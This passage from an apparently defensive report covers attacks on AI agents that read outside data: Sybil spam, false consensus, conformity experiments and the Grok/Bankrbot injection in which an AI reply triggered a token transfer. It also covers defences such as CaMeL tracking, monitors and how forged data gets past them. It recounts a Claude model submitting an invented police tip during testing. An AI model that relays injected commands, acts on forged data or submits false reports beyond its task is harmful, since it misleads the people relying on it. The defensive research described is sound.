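GitHub's *AI Scan for pull requests generally available* (2026) describes an AI scanner, released in October, that looks for vulnerabilities in proposed changes, including changes to shell scripts and other code that CodeQL doesn't cover. Its findings are advisory and cannot block a merge. It also doesn't scan pull requests from forks, which is how outsiders usually submit code. That restriction may protect the scanner, because a model that reads submitted code could be vulnerable to the kinds of attack in GitInject.

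Two weeks later, GitHub released a preview that scans a whole repository (*AI Scan for repositories in public preview*, 2026). The scan could find a flaw that arrived from a fork, but only after a maintainer had merged it. Maintainers can also require approval before a workflow runs for an outside contributor. This gives them a chance to stop a hostile pull request before it reaches the agent, but once they approve the run, the agent is as exposed as before.

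## Spam and false consensus in social channels

Large numbers of posts on a forum or social network can mislead an agent, much as fake stars can make a GitHub project look popular. In manipulation by volume, each post may be harmless, but the number of posts, their timing or their apparent agreement creates the false belief that many people independently think something. No single post needs to make that claim, so a filter that reads posts one at a time may find nothing wrong.

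Someone with many accounts on the DAO's forum could affect the lending service's agent in four ways.

| Effect | What happens on the forum | How the agent goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| False consensus | Many accounts express the same view | It acts on community support that doesn't exist |
| False emergency | Many accounts ask about the same problem within minutes | It pauses withdrawals when nothing is wrong |
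| Burying a true signal | Unrelated posts surround an honest report of a theft | It misses the report or gives it little weight |
| Exhaustion | More posts arrive than the agent or its human reviewers can handle | It runs out of budget, or the reviewers stop reading carefully |

Protecting the agent against one effect can expose it to another. An agent that ignores sudden bursts of posts will resist a false emergency but will also be slow to notice a real theft, because dozens of depositors would post about it within minutes.

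Researchers have studied false consensus much more than the other three. The nearest evidence on burying is a small test by Wang and Saxena, in which 240 ordinary headlines failed to distract a trading agent from one invented report. That report was dramatic, though, and a dull but true one might be easier to bury. The nearest evidence on exhaustion is the attack in GitInject that ran up the owner's bill, but it used a single pull request each time, not a flood. Neither experiment measured how human reviewers cope.

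### The 2017 net neutrality comments

Flooding a channel with fake messages is a tactic older than language models. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) consulted the public on repealing its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites and apps, or charging more for faster access to them. The FCC received more than 22 million comments, and the New York Attorney General later found that nearly 18 million were fake, as Arbel (2021) reported for the Associated Press.

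Route Fifty's *3 Companies Settle Over Millions of Fake Comments* (2021) attributes more than 8.5 million fake comments to a campaign for repeal, funded largely by three of the biggest broadband companies, and 7.7 million to one college student who wanted to keep the rules. The repeal campaign also sent half a million fake letters to Congress.

The campaign had hired marketing firms to recruit real supporters with prizes such as gift cards. Nearly all of the firms invented the responses instead, according to a passage of the Attorney General's report quoted by Common Dreams (2021). Some comments carried the names of real people who had not written them. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *N.Y. Attorney General* (2021) reports that investigators found no evidence that the broadband companies had direct knowledge of the fraud. Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments*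 (2021) gives the price as $4.2 million, or about 50 cents per comment.

About 4 million comments remain after subtracting the fakes, so the fakes outnumbered the rest by more than four to one. An agent that counted opinions might have reported a closely divided public, even though most of the comments came from one student and a handful of marketing firms. The Attorney General concluded that many of the comments provided "cover" for the repeal, which is a weaker claim than that they caused it.

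Three of the firms had also taken part in more than 100 other campaigns, and the investigators found about a million more fake comments in other government consultations, according to Law Street Media's *New York AG Investigation Report Finding 18 Million Fake Comments*. The three firms settled for $4.4 million.

### Why one person can pose as many

A forum would benefit from knowing which accounts belong to different people, and Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002) explains why this is so hard to determine. The paper concerns networks of computers whose only information about each other comes from messages. An entity is a real participant, and an identity is the name under which it appears. Honest entities present one identity each, while dishonest ones may present several.

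The model favours the defender by assuming that every message arrives, nobody can flood the network, and encryption works. Even so, a participant has only three ways to learn whether two identities belong to different entities: asking a trusted authority, testing the identities itself, or relying on identities it has already accepted to vouch for new ones.

A test can show that two identities are distinct only if it requires something one entity couldn't do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles at once. It also can't demand more than the weakest honest participant can manage. If an attacker has ρ times that participant's resources, the attacker can therefore pass as at least

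g = ⌊ρ⌋

participants, where the brackets mean rounding down. Someone with 50 times the computing power of the weakest participant can appear as 50 participants. This limit holds only if everyone takes the test at the same time. Otherwise, the attacker can use the same machine to pass the test again and again, and there is no limit on g.

Vouching doesn't solve the problem. If q accepted identities can admit a newcomer, an attacker who controls q of them can admit as many more as they like. If |C| honest participants test newcomers at different times, even an attacker with minimal resources can get ⌊|C|/q⌋ identities accepted. For example, if there are 1,000 honest participants and ten must vouch for each newcomer, the attacker can get 100 identities accepted.

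Many systems depend for their safety on the assumption that a few liars can't outweigh everyone else. Douceur points out that if each dishonest entity can pose as g identities, a system that tolerates a fraction φ of dishonest identities tolerates only a fraction φ/g of dishonest entities. A system designed to withstand dishonesty by a third of its members would fail if 0.67% of them were dishonest and each posed as 50.

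Without a central authority to certify identities, preventing a Sybil attack requires that participants have nearly equal resources, that they all test every identity at the same time, and that they accept a newcomer only when the number of participants vouching for it exceeds the number of dishonest participants. Douceur considers these conditions unrealistic in a large system.

Unlike this model, a forum has an operator who could act as the authority. Most operators don't check that each person has only one account, and DAOs have a particular reason not to. In *DAO-enabled decentralized physical AI*, Ballandies, Spychiger and colleagues (2026) describe how DAO members debate under pseudonyms on platforms such as Discord, Reddit and Telegram, where contributing takes almost no effort. They see this openness as a strength because it encourages people to take part, but it also leaves an agent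 reading the debate with little idea of how many people are speaking.

### Proof of personhood, stake, account age and rate limits

Proof of personhood, a scheme that tries to give each living person exactly one credential, comes closest to the authority in Douceur's argument. But *The Sybil Attack* doesn't explain how an authority would ensure that nobody gets two credentials. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* notes that in practice this takes a manual or in-person check, which may be expensive, and that somebody also has to find and cancel lost or stolen identities.

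A credential also shows only that a person exists, not that this person wrote the post. The fake FCC comments used real people's names, and the attackers in the November 2026 GitHub campaign used other people's accounts. People can also lend or sell their credentials. A strict credential scheme may silence an employee who wants to report a theft anonymously.

Requiring a stake, such as a deposit for each account, makes it expensive to hold many accounts but doesn't establish who owns them. A refundable deposit of $10 would have tied up $85 million for the 8.5 million industry comments, which would surely have ended that campaign. But 500 accounts on a DAO's forum would need only $5,000, a modest sum for an attacker hoping to influence a treasury worth millions.

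Deposits also favour people with money, as token voting does. Some DAOs try to limit the power of large holders with square-root voting, in which a person's votes equal the square root of their tokens. But a holder can gain votes by posing as many people: 10,000 tokens give 100 votes in one account and 1,000 votes when spread evenly over 100 accounts. Square-root voting therefore needs a separate check on identity.

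A minimum account age is a weaker barrier than it looks, because an attacker can open a thousand accounts on the same day and let them age at no extra cost. The requirement stops someone who opens new accounts in response to today's news, but not someone who prepared a year ago or who takes over old accounts. It also excludes an honest newcomer who is the first to notice a theft.

Rate limits restrict how often each account may post. If the limit is r posts a day and each account costs c, then P posts a day cost

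P × c / r

If each account is limited to five posts a day, someone who wants to publish 1,000 posts in a day needs 200 accounts. Those cost $200 at $1 each and nothing if accounts are free, so a rate limit adds little unless something else makes accounts expensive. The operator could instead limit the total number of posts the agent reads. This would control costs, but spam could use up the allowance before the agent reached a true report.

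These measures can still be worth having because they make large floods expensive and force an attacker to plan ahead. A small forum may need nothing more, but none of these measures lets an agent safely assume that 50 accounts belong to 50 different people.

### Do language models follow a crowd?

Creating a false consensus with fake accounts works only if the agent is influenced by how many accounts agree. Several experiments have tested for this influence by adapting the psychologist Solomon Asch's 1950s studies, in which people compared the lengths of lines after actors had unanimously given a wrong answer.

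Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, tested six recent models from the GPT-6, Claude 5.5 and Gemini families. Each model filled in the missing word in ten sentences 100 times to establish which words it preferred. It then chose between pairs of words, first alone and then after reading that 1, 2, 5 or 10 other participants had all picked the word it had chosen less often.

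The model had sometimes written some of these less popular words itself. It picked those words 22 percentage points more often after reading that one participant had picked them, and 49 points more often after reading that ten had. With ten participants, Claude Opus 5.5 shifted least, by 33 points, and Gemini 3.8 Flash shifted most, by 73. Words the model had never written gained 30 points if they barely changed the sentence's meaning, 24 if they changed part of it, and none if they changed it completely. Increasing the number of participants from five to ten made little difference.

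So the crowd moved these models towards plausible answers but not absurd ones. Many of the sentences had several reasonable completions, and accepting someone else's near-synonym is hardly a mistake. But resisting absurd answers gives an agent little protection on a forum, where false claims can be plausible. An agent may have no grounds to reject a claim that depositors are leaving, as with the false reports about recent software flaws that Park and colleagues gave to security agents.

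*LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) tested twelve open-weight (publicly downloadable) models on questions with one correct answer, alongside seven other participants who all gave the same wrong answer. On average, the models switched from their own answer to the group's in 13.3% of trials, and in 6.7% when told to reason first.

The conformity rate rose to 16.7% when the others supposedly belonged to the model's own group and fell to 7.6% when they supposedly belonged to another. Even meaningless labels, such as "blue group" or "green group", had this effect. In Asch's experiments, a single ally who gave the right answer made people far less likely to conform, but the models' conformity rose to 21.4% when the majority came from their own group and the correct ally came from the other. An honest forum member who contradicts a false consensus may therefore help less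 than one would hope, although these results come from models that answered without reasoning first.

The influence may not depend on a crowd. In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, Hu and Qu (2026) had six small open-weight models answer a question, read inserted text, and answer again. The text gave the wrong answer that the model had rated most likely after the correct one.

| Text inserted before the second answer | Correct answers the model abandoned |
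|---|---|
| A request to double-check | 10.3% |
| Six neutral reminders | 19.7% |
| The wrong answer six times, with no speaker | 66.5% |
| The wrong answer from six numbered people | 57.4% |
| The wrong answer from a panel of six experts | 79.4% |

Attributing the wrong answer to six people made it slightly less persuasive than repeating it with no speaker. Repetition was almost as effective when Hu and Qu reworded the answer each time, so removing exact duplicates would not be enough. The effect was also large when the wrong answer appeared in what looked like a corrupted log (67.7%) or a retrieved reference (80.4%). If larger models behave the same way, checking that each account belongs to a different person would only partly help, because one person could still sway the agent by repetition.

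Repetition corrected 63.1% of the models' initial mistakes when the repeated answer was right. An agent that ignored all repeated claims would therefore lose useful evidence.

The gap between 13.3% and 66.5% shows how much these rates depend on the set-up. Hu and Qu pushed each model towards the error it was most likely to make, counted only questions it had answered correctly at first, and used models with at most 9 billion parameters. Neither rate predicts how a current agent would behave on a forum. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) simulated social media and found that the effect of repetition also depended on the model.

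Telling a model which sources are more reliable may not be enough to protect it from false consensus. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) found that models normally preferred authoritative sources to social media, but this preference reversed when two social media sources agreed. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) found that models followed false claims more often when the sources seemed credible, and that results from a lookup tool were particularly persuasive. This could be a problem for an agent like DAO-AI, whose tool turns a forum thread into a sentiment score, because the score might seem more authoritative to the model than the posts behind it. Nobody appears to have tested this.

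There is no direct evidence of how spam affects governance agents, and no well-documented case of it steering a deployed one. These experiments put claims into a prompt and asked a question, whereas a deployed agent reads such claims among much other material and can often check other data. Capponi and colleagues planted no false posts when they tested DAO-AI, and the Sybil attack on Event Horizon's pool involved fake voters, not posts written to influence its agents. The danger is a reasonable inference from how models behave in the laboratory and how people have behaved in public consultations.

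### Grok and Bankrbot

A well-known theft through a social network did not depend on the volume of posts, although it looks like social manipulation. xAI's chatbot, Grok, has an account on X. Bankrbot is an agent that makes cryptocurrency transactions when people request them in public posts. Its developer, Bankr, had automatically set up a wallet for Grok's account. Nobody at xAI administered the wallet, and only Grok's account controlled it, according to Bankr's founder in BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*.

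On 4 May 2026, a user sent Grok a disguised message and asked for a translation. Grok's public reply contained a request for Bankrbot to transfer tokens. Bankrbot treated the reply as an order from the owner of a wallet linked to Grok and sent 3 billion DRB tokens, worth roughly $150,000 to $200,000 (OECD, *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet*). The recipient reportedly sold them soon afterwards (AI Incident Database, *Incident 1556*). Bankr says that about 80% of the money has come back and that the rest is in dispute. The blockchain shows the transfer, but the account of how it happened comes from posts on X and press reports.

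This was an instruction injection that passed through two agents. It did not depend on volume, since a thousand copies of the message would have given Bankrbot no better reason to pay. The remedies for fake accounts would not have helped either, because Grok's account was genuine and Bankrbot correctly identified it as the sender. The mistake was to treat anything the account posted as a decision by the wallet's owner, when any stranger could ask Grok to repeat something. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* likewise attributes the failure to treating language as authority.

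Bankr seems to have known of the risk. According to Bankless, a co-founder had announced that Bankr would stop responding to Grok in order to protect the wallet's future income. That restriction had evidently stopped working by May 2026.

### A false police tip with no attacker

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website, although nobody had tried to make it do so. Anthropic was running an automated test in which the model invented example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and then carried them out, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). One page had a form for tips about the case, and the model wrote that it recalled seeing someone in the area who matched the description.

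Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model's instructions prohibited creating accounts, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms. The police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them in October, a delay they called "unacceptable". They found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached investigators. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of this and similar cases as minimal.

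The case poses a problem for anyone designing a monitoring agent, even though it involved only one tip and the police were not relying on an agent to read it. The sender had neither a motive nor a network of fake accounts, the usual signs of an attack. If many people gave their agents similarly loose instructions, a public form could fill with invented reports from unconnected senders, and a search for coordinated accounts, like the one StarScout ran on GitHub, might find nothing.

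Proof of personhood might have blocked this tip, but it would also deter witnesses who are afraid to give their names. The text offered a better clue, because it mentioned someone "matching the description" when the web page did not describe a suspect.

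## Keeping outside data from controlling the agent

Identity checks, deposits and posting limits reduce how much hostile text reaches an agent, but some will get through. Other defences limit what that text can do once it arrives. Some change the model itself. Others control the text it reads, the actions it proposes, when it plans, or how each piece of data moves through the system.

### Training the model

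Developers train models on examples in which outside text contains a hostile command, and reward the models for ignoring the command. The models still have to use the rest of the text, since an email containing a hostile command may also contain the invoice number the user asked for. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) warn in *PIPETTE* that a model trained with a single score for the whole task can learn to give up whenever outside text looks suspicious, which stops the attack but leaves the user's work undone.

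The training examples also need variety. The researchers compared two automated ways of generating attacks on a small model, Qwen3-4B. Attacks from one method succeeded 68.75% of the time and attacks from the other 33.39%, but the model trained on the more successful attacks was easier to fool than the model trained on the less successful ones. The strongest of three unfamiliar attacks succeeded against it 47.5% of the time, compared with 27.5% for the other model. A generator that finds one working trick tends to keep rewording it, and the model then learns to resist that trick and little else.

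PIPETTE rewards the generator for finding new kinds of attack and corrects the model's output piece by piece instead of scoring the whole task. On AgentDojo, attackers who revised their text after each attempt succeeded 0% to 10% of the time, depending on the model. The trained models did ordinary work about as well as they had before training.

### Screening text and checking actions

A classifier can screen incoming text before the agent reads it and block anything that looks like a command. This is easy to add because the agent doesn't have to change. But when Choi and colleagues tested one such classifier, Llama Prompt Guard 2, it detected only 34.9% of the instruction injections. It detected none of the 108 agent data injections, since false data such as a forged sender's name contains no command to find.

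Another approach is to let the agent read the text but have a second model judge whether each action it proposes fits the user's request. This helps if the agent has abandoned its task, but an agent deceived by a forged label is still doing its task. AlignmentCheck, which works this way, approved the agent's behaviour in 94 of the 108 agent data injections. It referred the other 14 to a person but gave the right reason for only one of them, so a reviewer would usually have looked for the wrong problem.

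Fixed rules don't depend on a model's judgement. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026) describes a monitor that takes away some of the agent's tools once the agent reads untrusted content, and returns them when the user gives new input or starts a fresh session. The monitor can also check an action's details against a list, such as the payees the owner allows. Such rules protect only the actions they cover. The paper's example is Copilot's agent mode, which asks the user before running terminal commands but not before changing files in the workspace, including one with a setting that turns off all the confirmations.

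*Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kashyap, Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues, 2026) describes Argus, a system that puts the check in the operating system's kernel, which every program must go through to open a file or a network connection. Argus compares these operations with what the user asked for. It stops only the offending process and tells the agent what happened, so the agent can finish the task another way. In tests with four recent models, Argus stopped 61.1% to 100% of attacks, depending on the model, and the agents kept at least 96.8% of their usefulness.

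Argus suits agents that run commands on a computer, where stealing a password file looks different from ordinary work. It would help the lending service's agent much less, because pausing withdrawals over an invented theft involves the same operations as pausing them over a real one.

### Planning first and reading separately

An agent can also decide on its steps before it reads any outside text. Under this design, called plan-then-execute, a hostile email can't add a new step, but it can still supply a false value, such as an account number, for a planned step. A monitoring agent also has trouble planning fully in advance, since it often can't know what to do until it knows what has gone wrong.

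Separating the model that reads untrusted data from the model that plans allows more flexibility. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) describes Simon Willison's dual-LLM pattern, in which a privileged model plans and calls tools but never reads untrusted data directly. A quarantined model reads that data but has no tools and can only return values, which the privileged model can pass to a tool without reading them. In *SPA*, the quarantined model also has no memory of the plan and has to reply in a format that the planner fixed beforehand. This format can include a way to report that the data doesn't contain the answer.

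*AGENTSYS* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason to keep the two apart. An ordinary agent keeps everything it has read in its context, so a hostile command can influence it at every later step. In tasks with four rounds of tool use, commands that arrived in the first round succeeded 60.53% of the time. The rate fell to 15.38% for commands that arrived in the second round, 5.88% for the third and zero for the fourth.

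AgentSys gives each tool call to a worker with its own context, which passes back only values in an agreed format. With this separation alone, 2.19% of attacks on AgentDojo succeeded, and further checks reduced that to 0.78%. The agent completed 64.36% of ordinary tasks, slightly more than the 63.54% without the defence, perhaps because it had less irrelevant text to read. Separation therefore doesn't have to make an agent less useful, but it doesn't stop a worker from returning a wrong value, which the agent may then use.

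### CaMeL on a harmless task

CaMeL deals with this problem by adding data-flow tracking, which labels data by origin and limits which actions data with each label may influence. Its planner writes a short program instead of choosing one tool at a time. An interpreter runs the program and tracks where each value came from.

Suppose the DAO's secretary asks an agent to find the date of the next audit meeting in the auditor's latest email and send the treasurer a reminder. In simplified form, CaMeL would handle the request like this:

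1. The planner reads the request and the list of tools, but not the email. Its program fetches the email, gets the date from it, looks up the treasurer in the DAO's contact list, and sends the date to the address it finds there.
2. The interpreter fetches the email and gives it the label U, for untrusted, because someone outside the DAO wrote it.
3. The quarantined model reads the email and returns a date. The interpreter labels the date U as well, since it came from the email.
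4. The interpreter looks up the treasurer's address. Only the DAO's staff can edit the contact list, so the address gets no label.
5. Before sending the reminder, the interpreter applies the policy for outgoing mail. In this example, the policy lets untrusted data appear in a message but not determine who receives it.

If L(x) is the set of labels on a value x, anything computed from two values a and b takes the labels of both:

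L(f(a, b)) = L(a) ∪ L(b)

The policy allows an email only if

U ∉ L(recipient)

The date has the label set {U}, but it is only part of the message. The recipient's address has an empty label set, so the interpreter sends the email.

Now suppose the secretary asks the agent to send the reminder to whatever address the auditor gives in the email. The quarantined model extracts the address, so it carries the label U, and the interpreter blocks the reminder. According to Kashyap and colleagues, CaMeL can't then find another route by itself and needs the user's confirmation to continue.

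The interpreter would also block a genuine address, because the policy depends only on where the address came from. An attacker therefore gains nothing by making the email more persuasive, but the block interrupts the secretary even when the auditor is telling the truth.

The same method can protect secrets. The interpreter could label the DAO's unpublished accounts S, for secret, and refuse to send anything with that label to an outsider.

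### Normal and strict tracking

CaMeL's normal version tracks values, while its strict version also tracks the decisions that values influence. Suppose the secretary tells the agent to send the reminder to the technician if the auditor's email says the meeting is online, and to the caretaker if it doesn't. Both addresses come from the contact list, so neither is labelled U, and normal tracking allows the email. But whoever wrote the auditor's email has determined which person receives the reminder. Strict tracking adds the labels of the condition to whatever depends on it:

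L_strict(recipient) = L(recipient) ∪ L(condition)

The condition came from the email, so the recipient now carries the label U and the interpreter blocks the message.

A monitoring agent's command to pause withdrawals may contain no outside value, so normal tracking could find nothing wrong with it even if a stranger's forum post was the agent's only reason for pausing. Strict tracking would detect the post's influence, but a policy that forbids any outside influence on the decision would also stop the agent from responding to a real theft. A usable policy has to specify which outside sources may trigger a pause, and this can't be determined from the labels.

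Some systems relax their tracking to avoid blocking too much. Garby and colleagues note that FIDES, an earlier system, can optionally let through answers with only a few possible values, such as yes or no, because their influence is limited. This option was off in FIDES's own tests. Turning it on would be a poor choice for the lending agent, because a single "yes" to whether a theft has occurred is enough to cause a pause.

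Tracking can also miss leaks. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL updates a variable's label only on the branch of the program that runs, although skipping a branch can reveal information too. They also found that the ordinary code around the interpreter leaks information, because it retries a blocked program without tracking what each refusal reveals.

The LLMbda system has a computer-checked proof of noninterference. This means that if two runs start with the same trusted data and differ only in their untrusted data, every trusted result has the same probability in both, leaving aside whether a run finishes. A programmer can still promote untrusted data to trusted status, but only through an explicit step that an auditor can find in the code.

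An agent built with LLMbda resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks in AgentDojo's banking tasks. It completed about as many ordinary tasks as CaMeL did with its policy checks off, whereas turning those checks on halved CaMeL's score. This suggests that strong tracking need not reduce task completion so much, although banking is only one part of the benchmark.

Someone also has to write the policies, and Choi and colleagues know of no practical way to generate detailed ones automatically with high accuracy. *Trident* (2026) uses a third model, in addition to a planner and a reader, to write them. This model doesn't see tool results or the planner's requests. Otherwise, an attacker's text could influence the planner's requests and, through them, the policies meant to contain the attack. A fixed program checks the output of all three models.

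### The defences against forged labels

Choi and colleagues compared seven types of defence on AgentDojo, using GPT-5.2 each time. Instruction injections succeeded in 0.0% to 0.7% of tests across all the set-ups. The added defences account for little of this, since the rate was 0.2% without them. Success rates for agent data injections differed much more between set-ups.

| Added defence | What it controls | Agent data injections that succeeded |
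|---|---|---|
| None | | 49.1% |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | The text the agent reads | 50.0% |
| AlignmentCheck | Whether actions fit the request | 45.4% |
| IsolateGPT | The plan, made before reading | 40.7% |
| Random field names | How the agent's data looks | 28.7% |
| CaMeL without policies | Which model reads outside text | 25.0% |
| CaMeL, normal | Where values may go | 23.1% |
| Progent | Which actions the rules permit | 22.2% |
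| CaMeL, strict | Where values may go and what they may decide | 0.0% |

Some of these differences are tiny, with Progent and normal CaMeL only one attack apart out of 108. The result for normal CaMeL also reflects a bug, which Choi and colleagues reported to CaMeL's developers. When the quarantined model extracted a value from a tool's result, the software didn't carry over the label, so untrusted data could pass as trusted. A corrected version might do considerably better, so the table doesn't show how much protection normal tracking can give.

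Strict CaMeL stopped every attack but completed only 36.5% of ordinary tasks, compared with 86.5% for the agent with no added defence. Some attacks may have failed because an agent that completes fewer tasks gives an attacker fewer chances. Choi and colleagues also extended CaMeL's policies to cover the final answer shown to the user, which may have blocked some harmless work.

The agent completed 81.4% of ordinary tasks with Progent, which limits its actions by written rules, and 83.3% with random field names. An owner who can't accept losing half of the agent's work would probably choose one of these defences, but more than a fifth of the forgeries in this test got past each of them.

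### Random names and stripped characters

Randomising field names makes them harder for an attacker to forge. The software adds six random characters to each name, so "sender" might become "sender_x7k2qd", and tells the model to trust only fields with the right code. On a web page, the software gives each button a random identifier, as ChatGPT Atlas does.

Choi and colleagues added this to their test of six models outside any agent. On JSON records, the attack success rate fell from over 30% for every model to at most 3.0%, even when the attacker guessed the identifier correctly. On web pages, the rate fell to zero if the attacker didn't know the identifier, but returned to between 60% and 100% if the attacker guessed it. Identifiers therefore have to be unpredictable and change often. Ordinary accuracy hardly changed for most models, though Claude Opus 4.5 dropped from 81.2% to 74.1% on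 JSON records.

Random names worked less well inside a working agent, where 28.7% of attacks still succeeded. Most of the successful attacks added a false entry to a list that the agent processed as a whole, such as transactions to total. The agent counted the entry even though it lacked the right code. A fixed program that rejected entries without the code might do better than a model told to ignore them, but Choi and colleagues didn't test this.

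They also tried stripping out characters that a model might mistake for a field boundary, which cut the attack success rate to at most 3.0% on JSON records and 26.7% on web pages. But the same characters appear in web addresses and file paths, so removing them damaged legitimate data. Accuracy on ordinary JSON questions fell from over 80% to about 70%, and on web questions from nearly 100% to between 67.2% and 80.6%.

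### Using several defences at once

Security guidance often recommends layering defences so that one will catch what another misses. *DefenseComposer* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 13 defences, alone and in combination, on an agent using Gemini 2.5 Flash. Without any defence, the agent completed 80% of ordinary tasks, and 13.3% of attacks succeeded.

A light combination of defences, which marked the boundaries of outside text and limited the available tools, let through 0.4% of attacks while the agent completed 77.5% of its tasks. A combination of four defences stopped every attack, but the agent completed just 5% of its tasks. Most of those failures happened because the defences interfered with each other. For example, one would remove evidence from a document, and the next would then reject a legitimate action because that evidence was missing. When Chen and colleagues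 repaired the way the four passed information along, completion rose to 35%, still less than half the undefended agent's rate.

The extra layers didn't help much against a better-informed attacker either. When the researchers tailored attacks to each combination, the success rate was 8% against both the light and heavy combinations. Adaptive tests, in which attackers design or revise their attacks to target a specific defence, have generally shown published defences to be weaker than tests with fixed attacks suggest.

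### Can a model be made immune?

Many security researchers think that nobody can fully solve injection inside a language model. Their argument has four premises:

1. A model receives its instructions and outside data as one stream of text, with no enforced boundary between them.
2. It works out the role of each passage from patterns learned in training and not by a fixed rule, so it will sometimes be wrong.
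3. It can't simply ignore outside text, because using that text is part of the job.
4. An attacker chooses the text, can try many versions, and can use forms that the model never met in training.

If these are all true, training can make mistakes rarer but can't rule them out, so any guarantee has to come from controls outside the model. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) also concludes that reliable protection can't depend on the model's behaviour alone. In June 2026, Ariel Fogel, a researcher with the software-security organisation OWASP, called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*).

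The main reply is that attack success rates keep falling. In tests where attackers adapted their attempts against coding agents, Claude Fable 5 failed 0.41% of the time and the earlier Claude Opus 4.8 2.09%, according to Digital Applied (2026). The summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test, but also that the new model is more likely than its predecessors to follow some malicious instructions. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol scored 99.99% against direct injection and 97.13% against indirect injection, according to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026).

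On this view, the argument matters little because it shows that some risk remains but not how much, and people accept a small risk of error from human staff, who also fall for false emails. The first premise may also stop being true. Developers could build models that take in instructions and data through separate channels. This would help the models ignore commands in outside text, but not forged labels.

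Whether a low rate is low enough depends partly on how often an attacker can try. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If GPT-6 Sol's score means that 2.87% of indirect attempts succeed, an attacker making independent attempts would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once in 24 tries. But real attempts are not independent. According to VentureBeat, 17.8% of first attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6 when it operated a graphical interface without safeguards. If attempts were independent, success would be nearly certain within 20, but the measured rate was 78.6% after 200, or 57.1% with safeguards. In a restricted coding environment, none of the 200 attempts against the same model succeeded.

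The argument is right about guarantees, and the reply is right that many uses don't need one. A well-trained model is probably enough for an agent that summarises newsletters, but an agent that controls a DAO's money and reads a forum where anyone can post all day shouldn't depend on training alone. The falling rates also come largely from tests of hostile commands, so they are weak evidence of how well models resist forged data.

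### A correct label on a false reading

Even perfect tracking would only limit what outside data can influence; it wouldn't ensure that the data is true. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) acknowledges this in an example where an isolated model summarises emails for the planner. The emails can't affect which action the planner chooses, but an attacker can still manipulate the isolated model into writing a false summary.

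The summary can also be false when every model works properly. If the auditor's email gives the wrong date, the quarantined model will extract it accurately and the interpreter will label it U. The policy will allow it in the reminder, and the treasurer will turn up on the wrong day.

A similar mistake could cost the lending service more. Suppose its policy lets prices from a particular exchange, but not forum posts, trigger a pause in withdrawals. If a trader pushes that exchange's price down, as in the manipulative trade described earlier, the price will still carry the correct label, and the agent will pause withdrawals without breaking any rule.

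## Weighting sources

A trader who pushes the price on one exchange would have less influence over the lending service's agent if the agent combined several price feeds. Someone then has to decide how much each feed counts. Source weighting means letting some sources count for more than others in a decision.

### What a weight should measure

A weight can express how accurate a source usually is, how hard it is to tamper with, or how accountable it is, meaning whether the people behind a false report can be identified and penalized. These qualities often conflict. A small exchange may publish accurate prices all year and still be the cheapest place to manipulate a price. A price averaged over time is harder to manipulate but slower to show a real crash. An employee who reports a theft anonymously can't be held accountable but may know more than anyone else.

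A source's past record mostly measures accuracy, because most of its readings come from days when nobody was attacking it. It is little evidence of how the source would hold up once someone had a reason to corrupt it. Weighting sources by accuracy is sensible for routine work, such as a daily price report. For a decision that outsiders could profit from, such as pausing withdrawals, resistance to tampering should count for more, even if the estimate becomes a little less precise. An agent may therefore need different weights for different decisions.

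### What a signature proves

A price service can sign each reading with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The check fails if even one digit of the reading has changed, so a valid signature proves that someone with the secret key signed exactly that reading. If ordinary software does the checking, signatures also stop the forged sender names that fooled agents in earlier tests.

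A valid signature doesn't prove that a reading is true. The service that signed it may have made a mistake or lied, someone may have stolen the service's key, or the service may have accurately reported a price that a trader had manipulated. An old reading also keeps its valid signature, so an attacker could send yesterday's price again today. To prevent this, the service has to include the time in what it signs, and the agent has to reject readings that are too old.

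Signatures help with accountability, since a service can't easily deny sending a false reading that it signed. But knowing who sent a reading is not in itself a reason to believe it, so a signature alone doesn't justify giving a feed extra weight.

### Mean, median and weighted median

Suppose the agent reads seven price feeds. Five honest ones report 99, 100, 100, 101 and 102, and an attacker makes the other two report 40.

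The mean is the sum of the readings divided by their number:

(99 + 100 + 100 + 101 + 102 + 40 + 40) / 7 ≈ 83.1

Suppose seven feeds report 40, 40, 99, 100, 100, 101 and 102, and both readings of 40 are false. The mean is about 83, although no accurate feed reported anything near that. An agent using the mean would see a fall of about 17% from 100 and might pause withdrawals. The median, which is the middle reading when all of them are in order, is 100, the same as it would be without the false readings.

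To find a weighted median, the agent sorts the readings from lowest to highest and adds up their weights in that order. The weighted median is the first reading at which the running total reaches half of all the weight. Suppose the two false feeds, which give the lowest readings, have a weight of 0.3 each, perhaps because they had the best records, and the five honest feeds have 0.08 each, for a total of 1. The running total is 0.3 after the first false reading and 0.6 after the second, so the weighted median is the second false reading, 40.

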